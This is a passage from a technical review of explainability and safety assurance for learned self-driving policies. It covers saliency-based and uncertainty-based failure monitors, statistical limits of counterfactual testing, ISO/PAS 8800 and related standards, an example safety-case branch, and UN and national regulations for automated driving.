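Explanations are most useful for finding faults, since one scene in which a policy responds to the wrong thing shows that something needs fixing. They can also serve as a warning signal while the car drives, although other signals have worked better in recent comparisons. Showing that a policy has no serious faults is much harder, because it requires evidence about scenes that nobody has examined.

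### Finding faults

A developer looking for faults doesn't need every explanation to be faithful. A misleading map wastes some time, but a useful one suggests an experiment that can confirm the fault. The objects that CADET flags and the concepts that Motzkus and Bernhard switched off are leads that a developer could test this way.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from a real car on private test sites. The car's planner scores candidate trajectories by how closely they resemble human driving. The researchers replaced the planner's last layer with a classifier for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and a new layer that calculates the scores from those concepts alone. In simulation, this change altered the driving results by less than 1%. A screen in the car showed the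 concept values as percentages.

The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. But the concept classifier's value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. The car stopped in the same place after the team removed the cone, which rules out the cone as the cause. The evidence that the planner had mistaken something for a vehicle is weaker. The classifier's average precision was only 23%, so its labels describe only roughly what it responds to.

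In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, yet the "close to cyclist" value in the explanation stayed below 1%. A later analysis found that the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, but separate rule-based software had stopped the car. Someone who only watched the car would have concluded that it passed every time, whereas the explanation gave the team a reason to doubt those results. This is probably the best argument for using explanations alongside driving tests.

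A reassuring explanation would have been much less informative. If the value had risen to 90%, the team would have learned that the planner registered this cyclist on this course, but little about how it would respond to a cyclist at dusk.

### Turning maps into an alarm

A monitor calculates a number that should rise before the policy fails, so that a driver or a backup system can take over. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reported promising but preliminary results with this idea. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, developed it into a complete monitor for DAVE-2, a steering network of the same design as PilotNet. It works as follows:

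1. Make 20 copies of the camera image with random noise, calculate the gradient of the steering angle with respect to the pixels of each copy, and average the results. (Stocco and colleagues call this saliency map an attention map.)
2. Reduce the map to one number. The options are its average brightness, its change since the previous frame, and the error a second network makes when it tries to reproduce the map after learning from maps of normal driving.
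3. Take the highest value in each one-second window.
4. Fit a probability distribution to the values from normal driving, set the threshold at the 95th percentile, and raise an alarm whenever a window exceeds it.

The researchers tested the monitor in the Udacity simulator, where the network steers around a track at 30 mph. They had trained it in sunshine. To make the car leave the track, which they counted as a failure, they ran 51 laps in rain, snow, fog or darkness, and 20 sunny laps with deliberately spoiled networks, for example ones trained on wrongly labelled data. These laps produced 349 failures, about two thirds of them from the spoiled networks.

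*ThirdEye* claims to predict 98% of misbehaviours up to three seconds in advance. With the frame-to-frame score, the monitor raised an alarm in the window three seconds before 98% of the failures, but its precision was 44%, so more than half of the alarms were false. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that measures how unusual the camera image is without using the policy's internals, had an average recall of 86% and a precision of 31%.

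The 44% precision comes from a test set full of failures and would be far lower in ordinary driving. The threshold allows false alarms in 5% of normal windows. An hour contains 3,600 one-second windows, so a driver would get about 180 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds on average. If the car left the road once an hour, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be genuine.

The high recall also doesn't show that the monitor can predict when a failure will happen. If snow keeps the score above the threshold for a whole lap, there will be an alarm before every failure on that lap. According to the paper, Stocco and colleagues counted false alarms only on normal laps, so a constant alarm in snow would not count against the monitor. They suggest that recall hardly falls between one and three seconds before a failure because the spoiled networks are uncertain throughout the drive. A constant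 alarm may still be useful as a sign that the car is in conditions it can't handle.

### Why an unfaithful map can still give a warning

A saliency map can help predict failures without explaining how the network steers, because an alarm requires only a statistical link between unusual maps and failures. An edge detector could support the same kind of alarm, even though its output doesn't depend on the driving network at all. Fog hides edges, so the output would become unusually dark, and a monitor could warn the driver before the car left the road.

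An edge detector would be less useful for predicting a damaged network's failures in good weather, because the images look normal until the car is out of position. ThirdEye's frame-to-frame score gave a warning before nearly all of these failures, which suggests that its maps contain some information about the network.

But two of the three scores ignore where the bright patches are. Average brightness is the same whether a patch lies on the road or in the sky. The frame-to-frame score adds up signed differences, so it reduces to the change in average brightness and misses a patch that moves from a lane line to a tree. The researchers also expected maps to become dimmer and more scattered before a failure, yet the monitor raises an alarm when the score is high. The average-brightness score still gave a warning before 89% of failures, so it seems to work for some other reason.

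Even a faithful map may give no warning. If the policy brakes for stripes instead of pedestrians, and a pedestrian steps out where there is no paint, a faithful map might look like the map for any empty road, and its score would stay below the threshold. The threshold comes from normal driving, so the monitor treats any shortcut the policy uses in normal driving as normal, which makes this kind of monitoring a poor way to detect shortcuts.

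### Do other monitors work better?

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, retested ThirdEye on the same benchmarks. Two of them had worked on the original study, which treated 15 frames as one second even though the recordings had different frame rates. They corrected the time windows, then compared ThirdEye and SelfOracle against two measures of uncertainty. The first, from a deep ensemble, is how much the steering angles differ among networks trained from different random starting points. The second, from Monte Carlo dropout, is how much one network's output varies when it is run many times with random parts switched off.

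The table gives averages over 265 failures and windows one to three seconds ahead. The last column is calculated from each method's threshold, as in the example above.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | Expected false alarms per hour of normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 180 |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 36 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 36 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 4 |
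| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 4 |

ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than the ensembles because it has to compute a map for every image. It had higher recall than SelfOracle on the spoiled networks (95% against 57%) but much lower precision in bad weather.

Some of the ensembles' advantage may come from the set-up. Grewal and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized each method's score on these benchmarks, and that score weighted recall much more heavily than precision. A stricter threshold might have raised ThirdEye's precision but lost some recall. They also had to train new networks for the uncertainty methods and use them to score existing recordings. On the laps driven by spoiled networks, the ensemble was therefore probably reacting to images from a car in an odd position, not measuring the driving network's uncertainty.

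Results on newer planners are more modest. *Centaur* (2025) tested several uncertainty measures on the planner Hydra-MDP, and the best one identified 62.8% of the frames in which the planner would fail. Switching to a fallback whenever uncertainty was high lowered the overall driving score with every measure, so a monitor helps only if the car has a better option when the monitor flags a likely failure.

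In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) asked whether a monitor needs access to the planner's internals. They trained small networks to predict when the plans of VAD, a camera-based planner, would differ from the recorded driver's path by more than 2 m on average. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5.

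| Information given to the monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| VAD's internal planning features | 0.868 |
| Car's own motion, navigation command and planned trajectory | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.917 |

The internal features predict errors well, but the car's motion and planned trajectory alone predict them better. Because the planned trajectory also helps define the error, Advani and colleagues repeated the test with contact between the planned path and the road boundary, which the monitor can't calculate because it has no map. The internal features scored 0.780, and the motion and plan scored 0.818. For plans that pass within 1 m of another road user, the scores were almost equal, at 0.705 and 0.703. These tests are open-loop and don't include saliency maps, but they show that *ThirdEye* lacks a baseline that uses the car's speed and steering. Without one, we can't tell whether its maps add anything.

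A monitor can also score well on average if it only recognises difficult manoeuvres. Advani and colleagues found that the navigation command alone predicted errors in VAD's heading with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns. On strongly curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance.

### What 300 clean tests show

To argue that faults are absent, a developer might remove or move the pedestrian in many crossing scenes and find that the policy always responds correctly. If the policy fails in a share p of all such scenes, the probability of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

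(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean tests, the bound is about 1%, so a car that meets 50 such scenes a day could still fail every other day. To lower the bound to one failure in a million scenes, the developer would need three million clean tests.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 scenes are consecutive frames from only ten drives, and the policy behaves the same way throughout each drive, there are effectively ten tests and the bound is 26%. Tests also lose their value if developers keep correcting the policy until it passes the same 300 scenes, because a clean run was then certain to happen eventually.

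Most importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of scenes that the tests randomly sample. An engineer who edits scenes by hand chooses situations that she thinks of and that the editing software can handle. Suppose she uses only adult pedestrians in daylight, who account for 90% of crossings on the road, and the policy never fails at these. The other 10% involve darkness or a partly hidden pedestrian, and there it fails 20% of the time. The policy will pass all 300 tests, yet its failure rate on the road is 0.1 × 20% = 2%, twice the supposed upper bound.

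If an engineer deliberately picks hard scenes, the policy may fail more often in the tests than on the road. Testing on these scenes is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't show how often the policy would fail on the road.

### What a coverage argument would need

To carry the bound over to the road, a developer needs to show that the tests cover the operational design domain. One way is to divide the domain into categories, such as day and night, estimate from driving data how often each occurs, and draw scenes at random within each. If wₖ is the share of driving in category k and pₖ the upper bound on its failure rate, the overall bound is

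p ≤ w₀ + Σₖ wₖpₖ

where w₀ is the share of driving that fits no category, for which the developer has to assume the worst. With two categories and 300 clean tests in each, each bound is 1.2%, slightly higher than before because both have to hold at once with 95% confidence. If 0.5% of driving fits neither category, the overall bound is about 1.7%. No amount of testing within the two categories can bring it below 0.5%.

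The number of categories also grows quickly. Five conditions with four values each give 1,024 combinations, so 300 tests for each would take more than 300,000 scenes. Explanations could reduce the number of tests. If interventions show that the policy ignores the colour of a pedestrian's coat, the developer might argue that not every colour needs testing in every kind of weather. That argument assumes the policy ignores coat colour everywhere, including at night, when a dark coat is harder to see, so the developer would still have to test the assumption on a random sample of scenes.

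Even counterfactual tests with complete coverage would rely on the assumptions that the policy responds to an edited image as it would to a real one and that a correct response in a single frame leads to safe driving. Because the second assumption may fail, passing every test would put an upper bound on how often the policy uses the wrong information, but not on how often it crashes.

### Good features without good driving

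Removing a pedestrian from a scene can give the same result for two policies even when only one of them stops in time, and their attention maps could look the same too. Suppose both policies brake only for pedestrians, but one brakes half a second later. Each car is travelling at 10 m/s on a wet road, where it can slow down by 4 m/s², when a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead. The first car brakes at once and stops after 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m. The second travels another 5 m before it brakes, so it would need 17.5 m and hits the pedestrian at about 4.5 m/s. If we remove the pedestrian, both cars drive on.

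Checking only where a model's saliency falls can be misleading, as one steering experiment shows. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) adapted PilotNet from American roads to Australian highways, where cars drive on the left. They expected a well-adapted network to rely more on the left side of the road, and used integrated gradients to measure the share of saliency there.

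| Training | Saliency on the left | Mean squared steering error |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored American recordings only | 75% | 930 |
| Mirrored American recordings, then Australian ones | 53% | 3.51 |

Of the four networks the researchers trained, the first had the largest share of saliency on the left and the largest error. If the errors are in degrees, its typical error was about 30 degrees, against about 2 degrees for the second. A reviewer who approved the network with the most saliency on the left would have chosen the least accurate one. The researchers left trees, sky and surrounding objects out of this calculation, so the maps may also omit some of what the first network relied on.

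A policy may also get good results without using the right features. The policy that brakes for stripes can fit the recordings, planners can score well on nuScenes using only the car's own motion, and the car that stopped for the cyclist had a planner that ignored cyclists. Each result depends on something outside the policy, such as the choice of scenes or a backup system, and an assessor would have to show that this outside factor will still be present on the road.

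### When developers train the maps

An attention map is better evidence if nobody has trained the model to produce it. Suppose that, without such training, 80% of policies that rely on pedestrians have maps that highlight them, compared with 20% of policies that don't. An assessor who starts out 50% confident that a policy relies on pedestrians should then be 80% confident after seeing a map that highlights them.

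Now suppose the developer adds a loss that rewards approved maps, such as the attention loss for CIL++, and that 98% of policies that use the highlighted features then produce good maps, as do 95% of those that don't. The same map should raise the assessor's confidence that a policy uses those features only from 50% to 51%. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever training makes good maps common among policies that don't use the highlighted features.

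The training may still improve the policy, as it did for CIL++. But to check what the policy relies on, an assessor would need a test that was not used in training, such as removing pedestrians and measuring the change in speed.

Selecting models by their attention maps makes the maps weaker evidence of robustness. If developers train 20 versions and submit the one with the most sensible map, an assessor who sees only that map will give it too much weight. Written reasons have the same problem when developers reward a model for text that matches its trajectory.

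### Do explanations help people judge a driving model?

Researchers have run few controlled studies of explanations, and most don't measure whether people can judge a model's reliability. The study by Kenny and colleagues comes closest. After the tests on the real car, they described three of the situations to 120 people online, including the cone and the cyclist. Half received the concept explanation and half a generic one. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's initial, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 with the concept explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a large and statistically significant difference.

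These explanations helped people give up a wrong belief. But the researchers chose three cases in which the explanation supported the correct conclusion, so the study can't show whether people would also notice a misleading one. It also tested concept values, which are easier to read than an attention map.

Zemni and colleagues found that people who saw counterfactual scenes were better at predicting a flawed classifier's decisions. *ACTER* (2024) had a less encouraging result with counterfactuals that show which earlier actions would have prevented a crash in a simulated highway task. Participants rated these as significantly more useful than explanations that didn't suggest different actions, but were no better at diagnosing or correcting failures with them. People's opinion of an explanation is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps them.

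Studies of ordinary image classifiers also suggest that the benefits are limited. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that people predicted a classifier's output more accurately with saliency maps, but were right only 60.7% of the time. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked 240 people to identify the features a model relied on. Showing them various images with the model's predictions worked better than concept explanations and about as well as counterfactuals.

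That last result seems to conflict with the study of driving scenes, where counterfactuals gave people a clear advantage over images alone. The comparison images may explain the difference, because Sixt and colleagues generated artificial ones in which they could control each feature. Street scenes differ in many ways at once, which makes it harder to work out what changed the decision.

People's trust in a car is separate from the car's robustness. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) examines how errors in a car's explanations affect people's comfort, reliance, satisfaction and confidence in its driving, and concludes that accurate explanations are critical. None of these measures shows whether people trust a reliable car more than an unreliable one.

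Researchers could test whether explanations help people judge safety by taking several driving policies with known closed-loop crash rates, including some that drive badly but have convincing attention maps. One group of participants would watch videos of the policies driving, and another would watch the same videos with attention maps or counterfactual scenes. Both groups would then rank the policies by safety. If the second group's ranking matched the crash rates no better than the first group's, or if it favoured the bad policies with convincing maps, assessors would have little reason to trust a policy more because of such explanations.

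## What do engineering safety standards ask of explanations?

Safety standards for road vehicles require developers to argue that a system is safe and to support the argument with evidence, but they mostly don't specify whether that evidence should include explanations. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in vehicles, treats explainability as a property that matters for safety. Neither its published outline nor specialists' lists of its requirements specifically require attention maps or counterfactual scenes.

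### One missed pedestrian, three standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes three documents that could apply when a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, depending on the cause. ISO 26262 (2018) covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electronics or software. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the system doesn't perform well enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adapts and extends both standards for AI elements.

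| Why the car did not brake | Relevant standard |
|---|---|
| A loose connector cuts off the camera images | ISO 26262 |
| A programming error in ordinary code delays the brake command | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun hides her from a camera that works as designed | ISO 21448 |
| The policy learned to brake for stripes, and she crosses away from them | ISO 21448, as extended by ISO/PAS 8800 |
| A memory fault corrupts the policy's trained parameters | ISO 26262, as adapted by ISO/PAS 8800 |

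Explanations are most useful when the policy has learned to brake for the stripes, because nothing is broken and an engineer who inspects the hardware and code will find no fault. The older standards offer little help with this. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) points out that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, although Simkin (2023) notes in *AI and Functional Safety* that ISO 21448 has an annex section on machine learning.

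ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain of causes and effects through which an AI element can cause harm. In the clause quoted in *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), a triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency, which results in an AI error that can spread through the system. At our crossing, the triggering condition is a pedestrian away from the stripes, the insufficiency is the policy's reliance on stripes, and the error is a plan that doesn't brake. Driving tests can reveal the error, but to find the insufficiency, an engineer needs something like the same scene with the stripes removed.

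### Is explainability a requirement in ISO/PAS 8800?

In ISO documents, the word "shall" marks a requirement. Annexes labelled "informative" contain background and examples, and a developer can ignore them and still claim to conform. ISO/PAS 8800 has many requirements, but ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

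Priyadershi and colleagues find explainability in Annex D, an informative (non-normative) annex on the safety-related properties of AI systems. ISO's general definition of explainability, quoted in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions*, is an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. A plausible but unfaithful attention map would not meet this definition, because the factors it shows did not produce the result.

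Annex G of ISO's August 2024 draft, also informative, lists training measures that include "Verifying feature selection", "Attention or saliency maps" and "Interpretable latent features". The published edition's contents list gives only the annex's title, so these headings could have changed. That seems unlikely, because the published edition has the same number of pages as the final draft, on which ISO's members voted between August and October 2024. The table summarises the status of each item.

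| Item | Place in ISO/PAS 8800 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Annex D | Safety-related property in an informative annex |
| Attention or saliency maps | Annex G, in the August 2024 draft | Example of a measure |
| Counterfactual analysis | Clause 9 | Listed technique |
| Causal Bayesian networks | Clause 13 | Listed technique |
| Safety analysis that identifies AI errors and insufficiencies | Clause 13 | Requirement |
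| Evidence for confidence that the system has no unintended functionality | Clause 12 | Requirement |

A listed property can still become binding within a project. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends using the safety properties, among other inputs, to derive a project's AI safety requirements. For example, a team might require the car to record which object caused each emergency stop. Because the team must verify all of the project's AI safety requirements, it would then need evidence that the recorded object really was the cause.

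### An assurance argument without explanations

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through much of the specification for a network that detects traffic signs. Hawkins belongs to the British committee that mirrors the ISO group responsible for the document. The example starts with safety requirements for the whole component:

- It detects a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
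- Where there is no stop sign, it correctly reports none in more than 99% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins translates these into a minimum average precision of 0.90, which must hold across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign. The argument covers the training data, the choice of model and the results on separate verification images. In one test, the network falls below the minimum when artificial haze reaches about half its maximum strength. The argument doesn't include any explanation of what the network responds to.

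This example suggests that a developer can build an argument under ISO/PAS 8800 from performance tests alone. Hawkins says the example doesn't address every requirement, so it can't prove that explanations are never necessary. It also covers a component whose output is easy to check, since an image either contains a stop sign or doesn't. A driving policy has many acceptable outputs, and a plan that looks correct may depend on the wrong object.

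The requirement on unintended functionality gives explanations the clearest role of any that Hawkins lists. A detector that recognises junctions instead of signs could pass verification if nearly every junction in the test images has a sign. Removing the sign from some of the images would expose the fault. The requirement doesn't mention such a test, but an assessor could reasonably ask how the developer gained confidence in the detector without one.

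### Matching explanations to clauses

Priyadershi and colleagues argue that safety standards require more than many popular explanation methods can provide. They derived 19 criteria from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning. They then judged whether the type of output from each of six explanation methods could satisfy each criterion. For example, one criterion requires a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for the inputs, fails this criterion because it produces a ranked list with no directed links from cause to effect.

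| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model (a diagram of causes and effects with estimated strengths) | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanations | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasons written by a driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The causal methods clearly outscored the other methods in identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents. For hazard identification, a structural causal model scored 8 out of 8, while counterfactual explanations, the best of the other methods, scored 3. The causal methods had no advantage in the other four stages of development and use, including verification and monitoring on the road. Attention maps were not among the six methods, but like Grad-CAM they lack arrows from cause to effect, so they would probably score about the same as it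 did.

These scores depend heavily on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues assume that when a clause refers to causes, it means causes in Judea Pearl's sense, which require evidence about interventions. They acknowledge that other readings would favour particular methods less. An engineer who reads the clause as requiring a well-reasoned account of what went wrong could satisfy it with several kinds of evidence. The researchers, who all work for NVIDIA, also did the scoring themselves, and outside raters have not yet checked it as planned.

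The scores also don't measure whether an explanation is correct, since a causal diagram with the wrong arrows gets full marks. Priyadershi and colleagues tested this on a VLA with 1,996 recorded driving clips, to which they applied seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog, darkness and motion blur. Their fitted causal model showed a path to the planned trajectory for only four of the seven at the standard statistical threshold, and only three at a stricter one. Comparing the plans for disturbed and undisturbed clips directly showed an effect for all seven.

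The paper describes that simple comparison as correlational, but it is an intervention, because the researchers added the disturbances themselves and compared the disturbed clips with clean versions of the same clips. The result is therefore more favorable to interventions than the scoring suggests. The six methods also don't include removal tests, which measure the size of an object's effect. These tests can supply one link in the causal chain without a complete causal model of the system.

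In one clip, changing the brightness as the car approached a stop signal moved the planned trajectory by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes, the causal model identified a symptom further down the causal chain, and the driving model's written reasons did not change. An investigator who relied on any of these three explanations would have missed the cause.

### Other standards and methods

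UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, the standard requires rigorous justification of safety claims and lists adversarial vulnerability and non-determinism among the problems with deep networks. A developer who supports a safety claim with an attention map should therefore also justify trusting the map.

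AMLAS guides developers through six stages, from defining a component's scope to deploying it on the road. Priyadershi and colleagues cite it as a source for criteria on tracing hazards, monitoring a system and locating faults. A developer could meet several of these criteria without explanations, for example by monitoring uncertainty. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on assurance during development, which matters because a driving policy may encounter new kinds of scene after release.

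ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole. ISO was still preparing it when ISO/PAS 8800 came out. ISO describes Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so the annex probably gives explanations a similar status to the one they have in ISO/PAS 8800. Outside the car industry, ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a general specification on approaches to explainability and interpretability.

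IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency for groups such as users, certifiers and accident investigators. A car that gives its passengers a reason for stopping is more transparent to them than one that doesn't. But the passengers can't check whether that reason is what made the car stop, so this kind of transparency adds little evidence of robustness.

An explanation can create a hazard in a VLA, because a model that writes out its reasons before it plans takes longer to respond. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument for a language model in a vehicle, where the danger is that the car steers too late, and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. The developer of a VLA that explains before it plans would have to include the added delay in the safety argument.

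### A revision has begun

ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which is less formal than a full International Standard. ISO changed its status to "to be revised" on 10 February 2026, according to the Serbian national catalogue. An earlier plan for a revised specification in several parts has ended, and the proposal for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026) was abandoned on 16 March.

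The replacement will be a series of International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the terms, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add detail for specific methods such as machine learning. The Serbian catalogue lists both parts as registered projects dated 7 October 2026, so their requirements are far from settled.

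The same working group is also preparing two technical reports. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) will provide examples. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) seems a suitable place for guidance on testing whether an explanation is faithful, although nothing in its title indicates that it will include any.

### Building one branch of a safety case

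A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), recommends starting this work when a project begins. For removal tests, that means choosing the scenes and the pass mark before seeing any results.

Suppose the broad claim is that a car responds safely to pedestrians on town streets. Suppose also that its planner receives a list of objects, as PlanT 2.0 does. One supporting claim might be that the planner does not depend on roadside objects irrelevant to the car's path, such as billboards and mailboxes. A developer could set out this branch of the argument as follows (the figures are invented).

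- **Claim:** In at least 99.9% of scenes, removing an irrelevant roadside object changes the planned speed by less than 0.5 m/s and the path by less than 0.2 m on average.
- **Definition:** An object is irrelevant if it is stationary, stays at least 3 m from the planned path and hides nothing from view. People, signs and traffic lights never count as irrelevant.
- **Evidence:** The developer draws 3,000 scenes at random from separate drives and removes one irrelevant object from each. No change exceeds the limits, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate, by the calculation in the previous section.
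- **Assumptions:** The scenes represent the operational design domain, deleting an object from the list has the same effect as its absence from the road, and the tested planner is the one in the car.
- **Inference:** If removing an object doesn't change the plan, the plan doesn't depend on that object.

An existing planner might well fail this test. Reordering PlanT 2.0's object list changed its planned speed by 2 m/s or more in about 1% of cases. If removing an object had the same effect, around 30 of the 3,000 tests would exceed the limit even if the planner had not learned to react to billboards. The developer would have to fix that instability before the removal tests could support the claim.

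The example argument in ISO's August 2024 draft has "assurance claim points", places where the developer adds reasons for trusting a particular assumption, inference or piece of evidence. An assessor can use the same idea to look for weaknesses.

| Part of the branch | Objection | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A parked van may hide a child, so caution near it is sensible | People review a sample of the objects classed as irrelevant |
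| Assumption about the scenes | Most of the recordings come from dry summer days | Sample each season and weather condition according to how often it occurs |
| Evidence | The team may have adjusted the planner until it passed these scenes | Someone outside the team supplies new scenes |
| Inference | Two billboards may have the same effect, so removing one changes nothing | Remove all irrelevant objects at once |
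| Limit on speed change | Small changes may add up as the car moves | Repeat the test in closed loop |

The objection about small changes matters because their effects can add up over time. If a billboard makes the car drive 0.4 m/s too fast in every frame, each removal test passes. But after ten seconds the car is 4 m further on than it would have been without the billboard, which may be enough to reach the crossing before the pedestrian has cleared it.

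The assessor should also ask how the 99.9% figure was derived, because it has no justification without safety analysis and requirements for the whole system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. It argues that this assumption doesn't hold for level 3 systems, which drive by themselves in limited conditions. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes system-level safety analysis and requirements as a precondition for starting the specification's AI process.

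Even without flaws, this branch would support only part of the broad claim. A planner that ignored every object on the road would pass all 3,000 tests, because removing a billboard would never change its plan. The safety case therefore needs a second branch showing that the planner responds to pedestrians wherever they cross, and a third showing that it stops in time.

### What would an attention map add?

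An attention map can't replace the removal tests in this branch. The claim is that irrelevant objects have almost no effect, and a low attention weight doesn't establish that. Only a weight of zero would, and the softmax gives every object some weight. In PlanT 2.0, attention also missed about 15% of the objects that mattered at intersections.

The map could still help the developer find counterexamples. Suppose 1% of roadside objects wrongly affect the plan, and attention flags 85% of these but only 10% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 objects, it would flag 850 that affect the plan and 9,900 that don't. About 8% of the flagged objects would affect the plan, so 1,000 removal tests on flagged objects would find about 79 faults, compared with about 10 for tests on randomly chosen objects.

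The objects that attention didn't flag would still include 150 faults among 89,250, or about 0.17%. That is much lower than 1% but above the 0.1% that the claim allows. The figures also assume that attention works as well for billboards as for the traffic in the PlanT 2.0 experiments, which nobody has tested.

The developer should keep the two sets of tests separate in the safety case. Any fault among the flagged objects is evidence against the claim, but the developer can use only the random sample to calculate the failure rate.

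## What do vehicle regulators require manufacturers to explain?

Regulators mostly require manufacturers to show that an automated driving system (ADS) is safe, and several also require the car to record certain events. An ADS is the hardware and software that together do the driving, so a learned policy is only one part of what an authority assesses. The table shows the status of six sets of rules in late 2026.

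| Rules | Must the maker explain how the system decides in general? | Must it be able to reconstruct a particular decision? | Do they mention attention maps or counterfactual tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Yes, as part of a safety case | Partly, from recorded data | Not in published summaries |
| UN Regulation 157 (lane keeping) | Yes, in outline | No, only listed events | No |
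| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, in outline | No, only listed events | Not in its documentation list or performance requirements |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to later rules | Left to later rules | No |
| US federal rules | Not before sale | No, but it must report crashes | No |
| China's GB 44721 and GB 44497 | Probably, as part of a safety case | Partly, from recorded data | Not in published summaries |

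### The new UN rules

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) voted for rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There is a version for each of the two treaties WP.29 works under. Countries that apply a UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States and China, produces Global Technical Regulations, which members then consider adding to their national law.

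The version under the 1958 Agreement is still a draft, despite headlines about its adoption. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the member countries on 30 July 2026 as draft Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and enter into force six months later, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The other version, which GlobalAutoRegs calls "GTR No. 26", falls under the 1998 Agreement. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of that agreement is expected to start bringing some or all of such a text into national law, or to tell WP.29 in writing why it can't.

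Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told WP.29 that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers therefore have a lot to explain but can choose much of the evidence. They could include removal tests like those in the previous section, or rely entirely on driving tests.

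WP.29 is also preparing a guidance document, which can't create new obligations and which GlobalAutoRegs expects it to vote on in March 2027. Under one proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard in paragraph 3.2.3(b), which requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), encourages them to describe why they chose their scenarios for testing how the system hands over or stops when it can't continue. Both explanations concern how the manufacturer judges the system, so a manufacturer could give them without knowing whether its policy brakes for people or for stripes.

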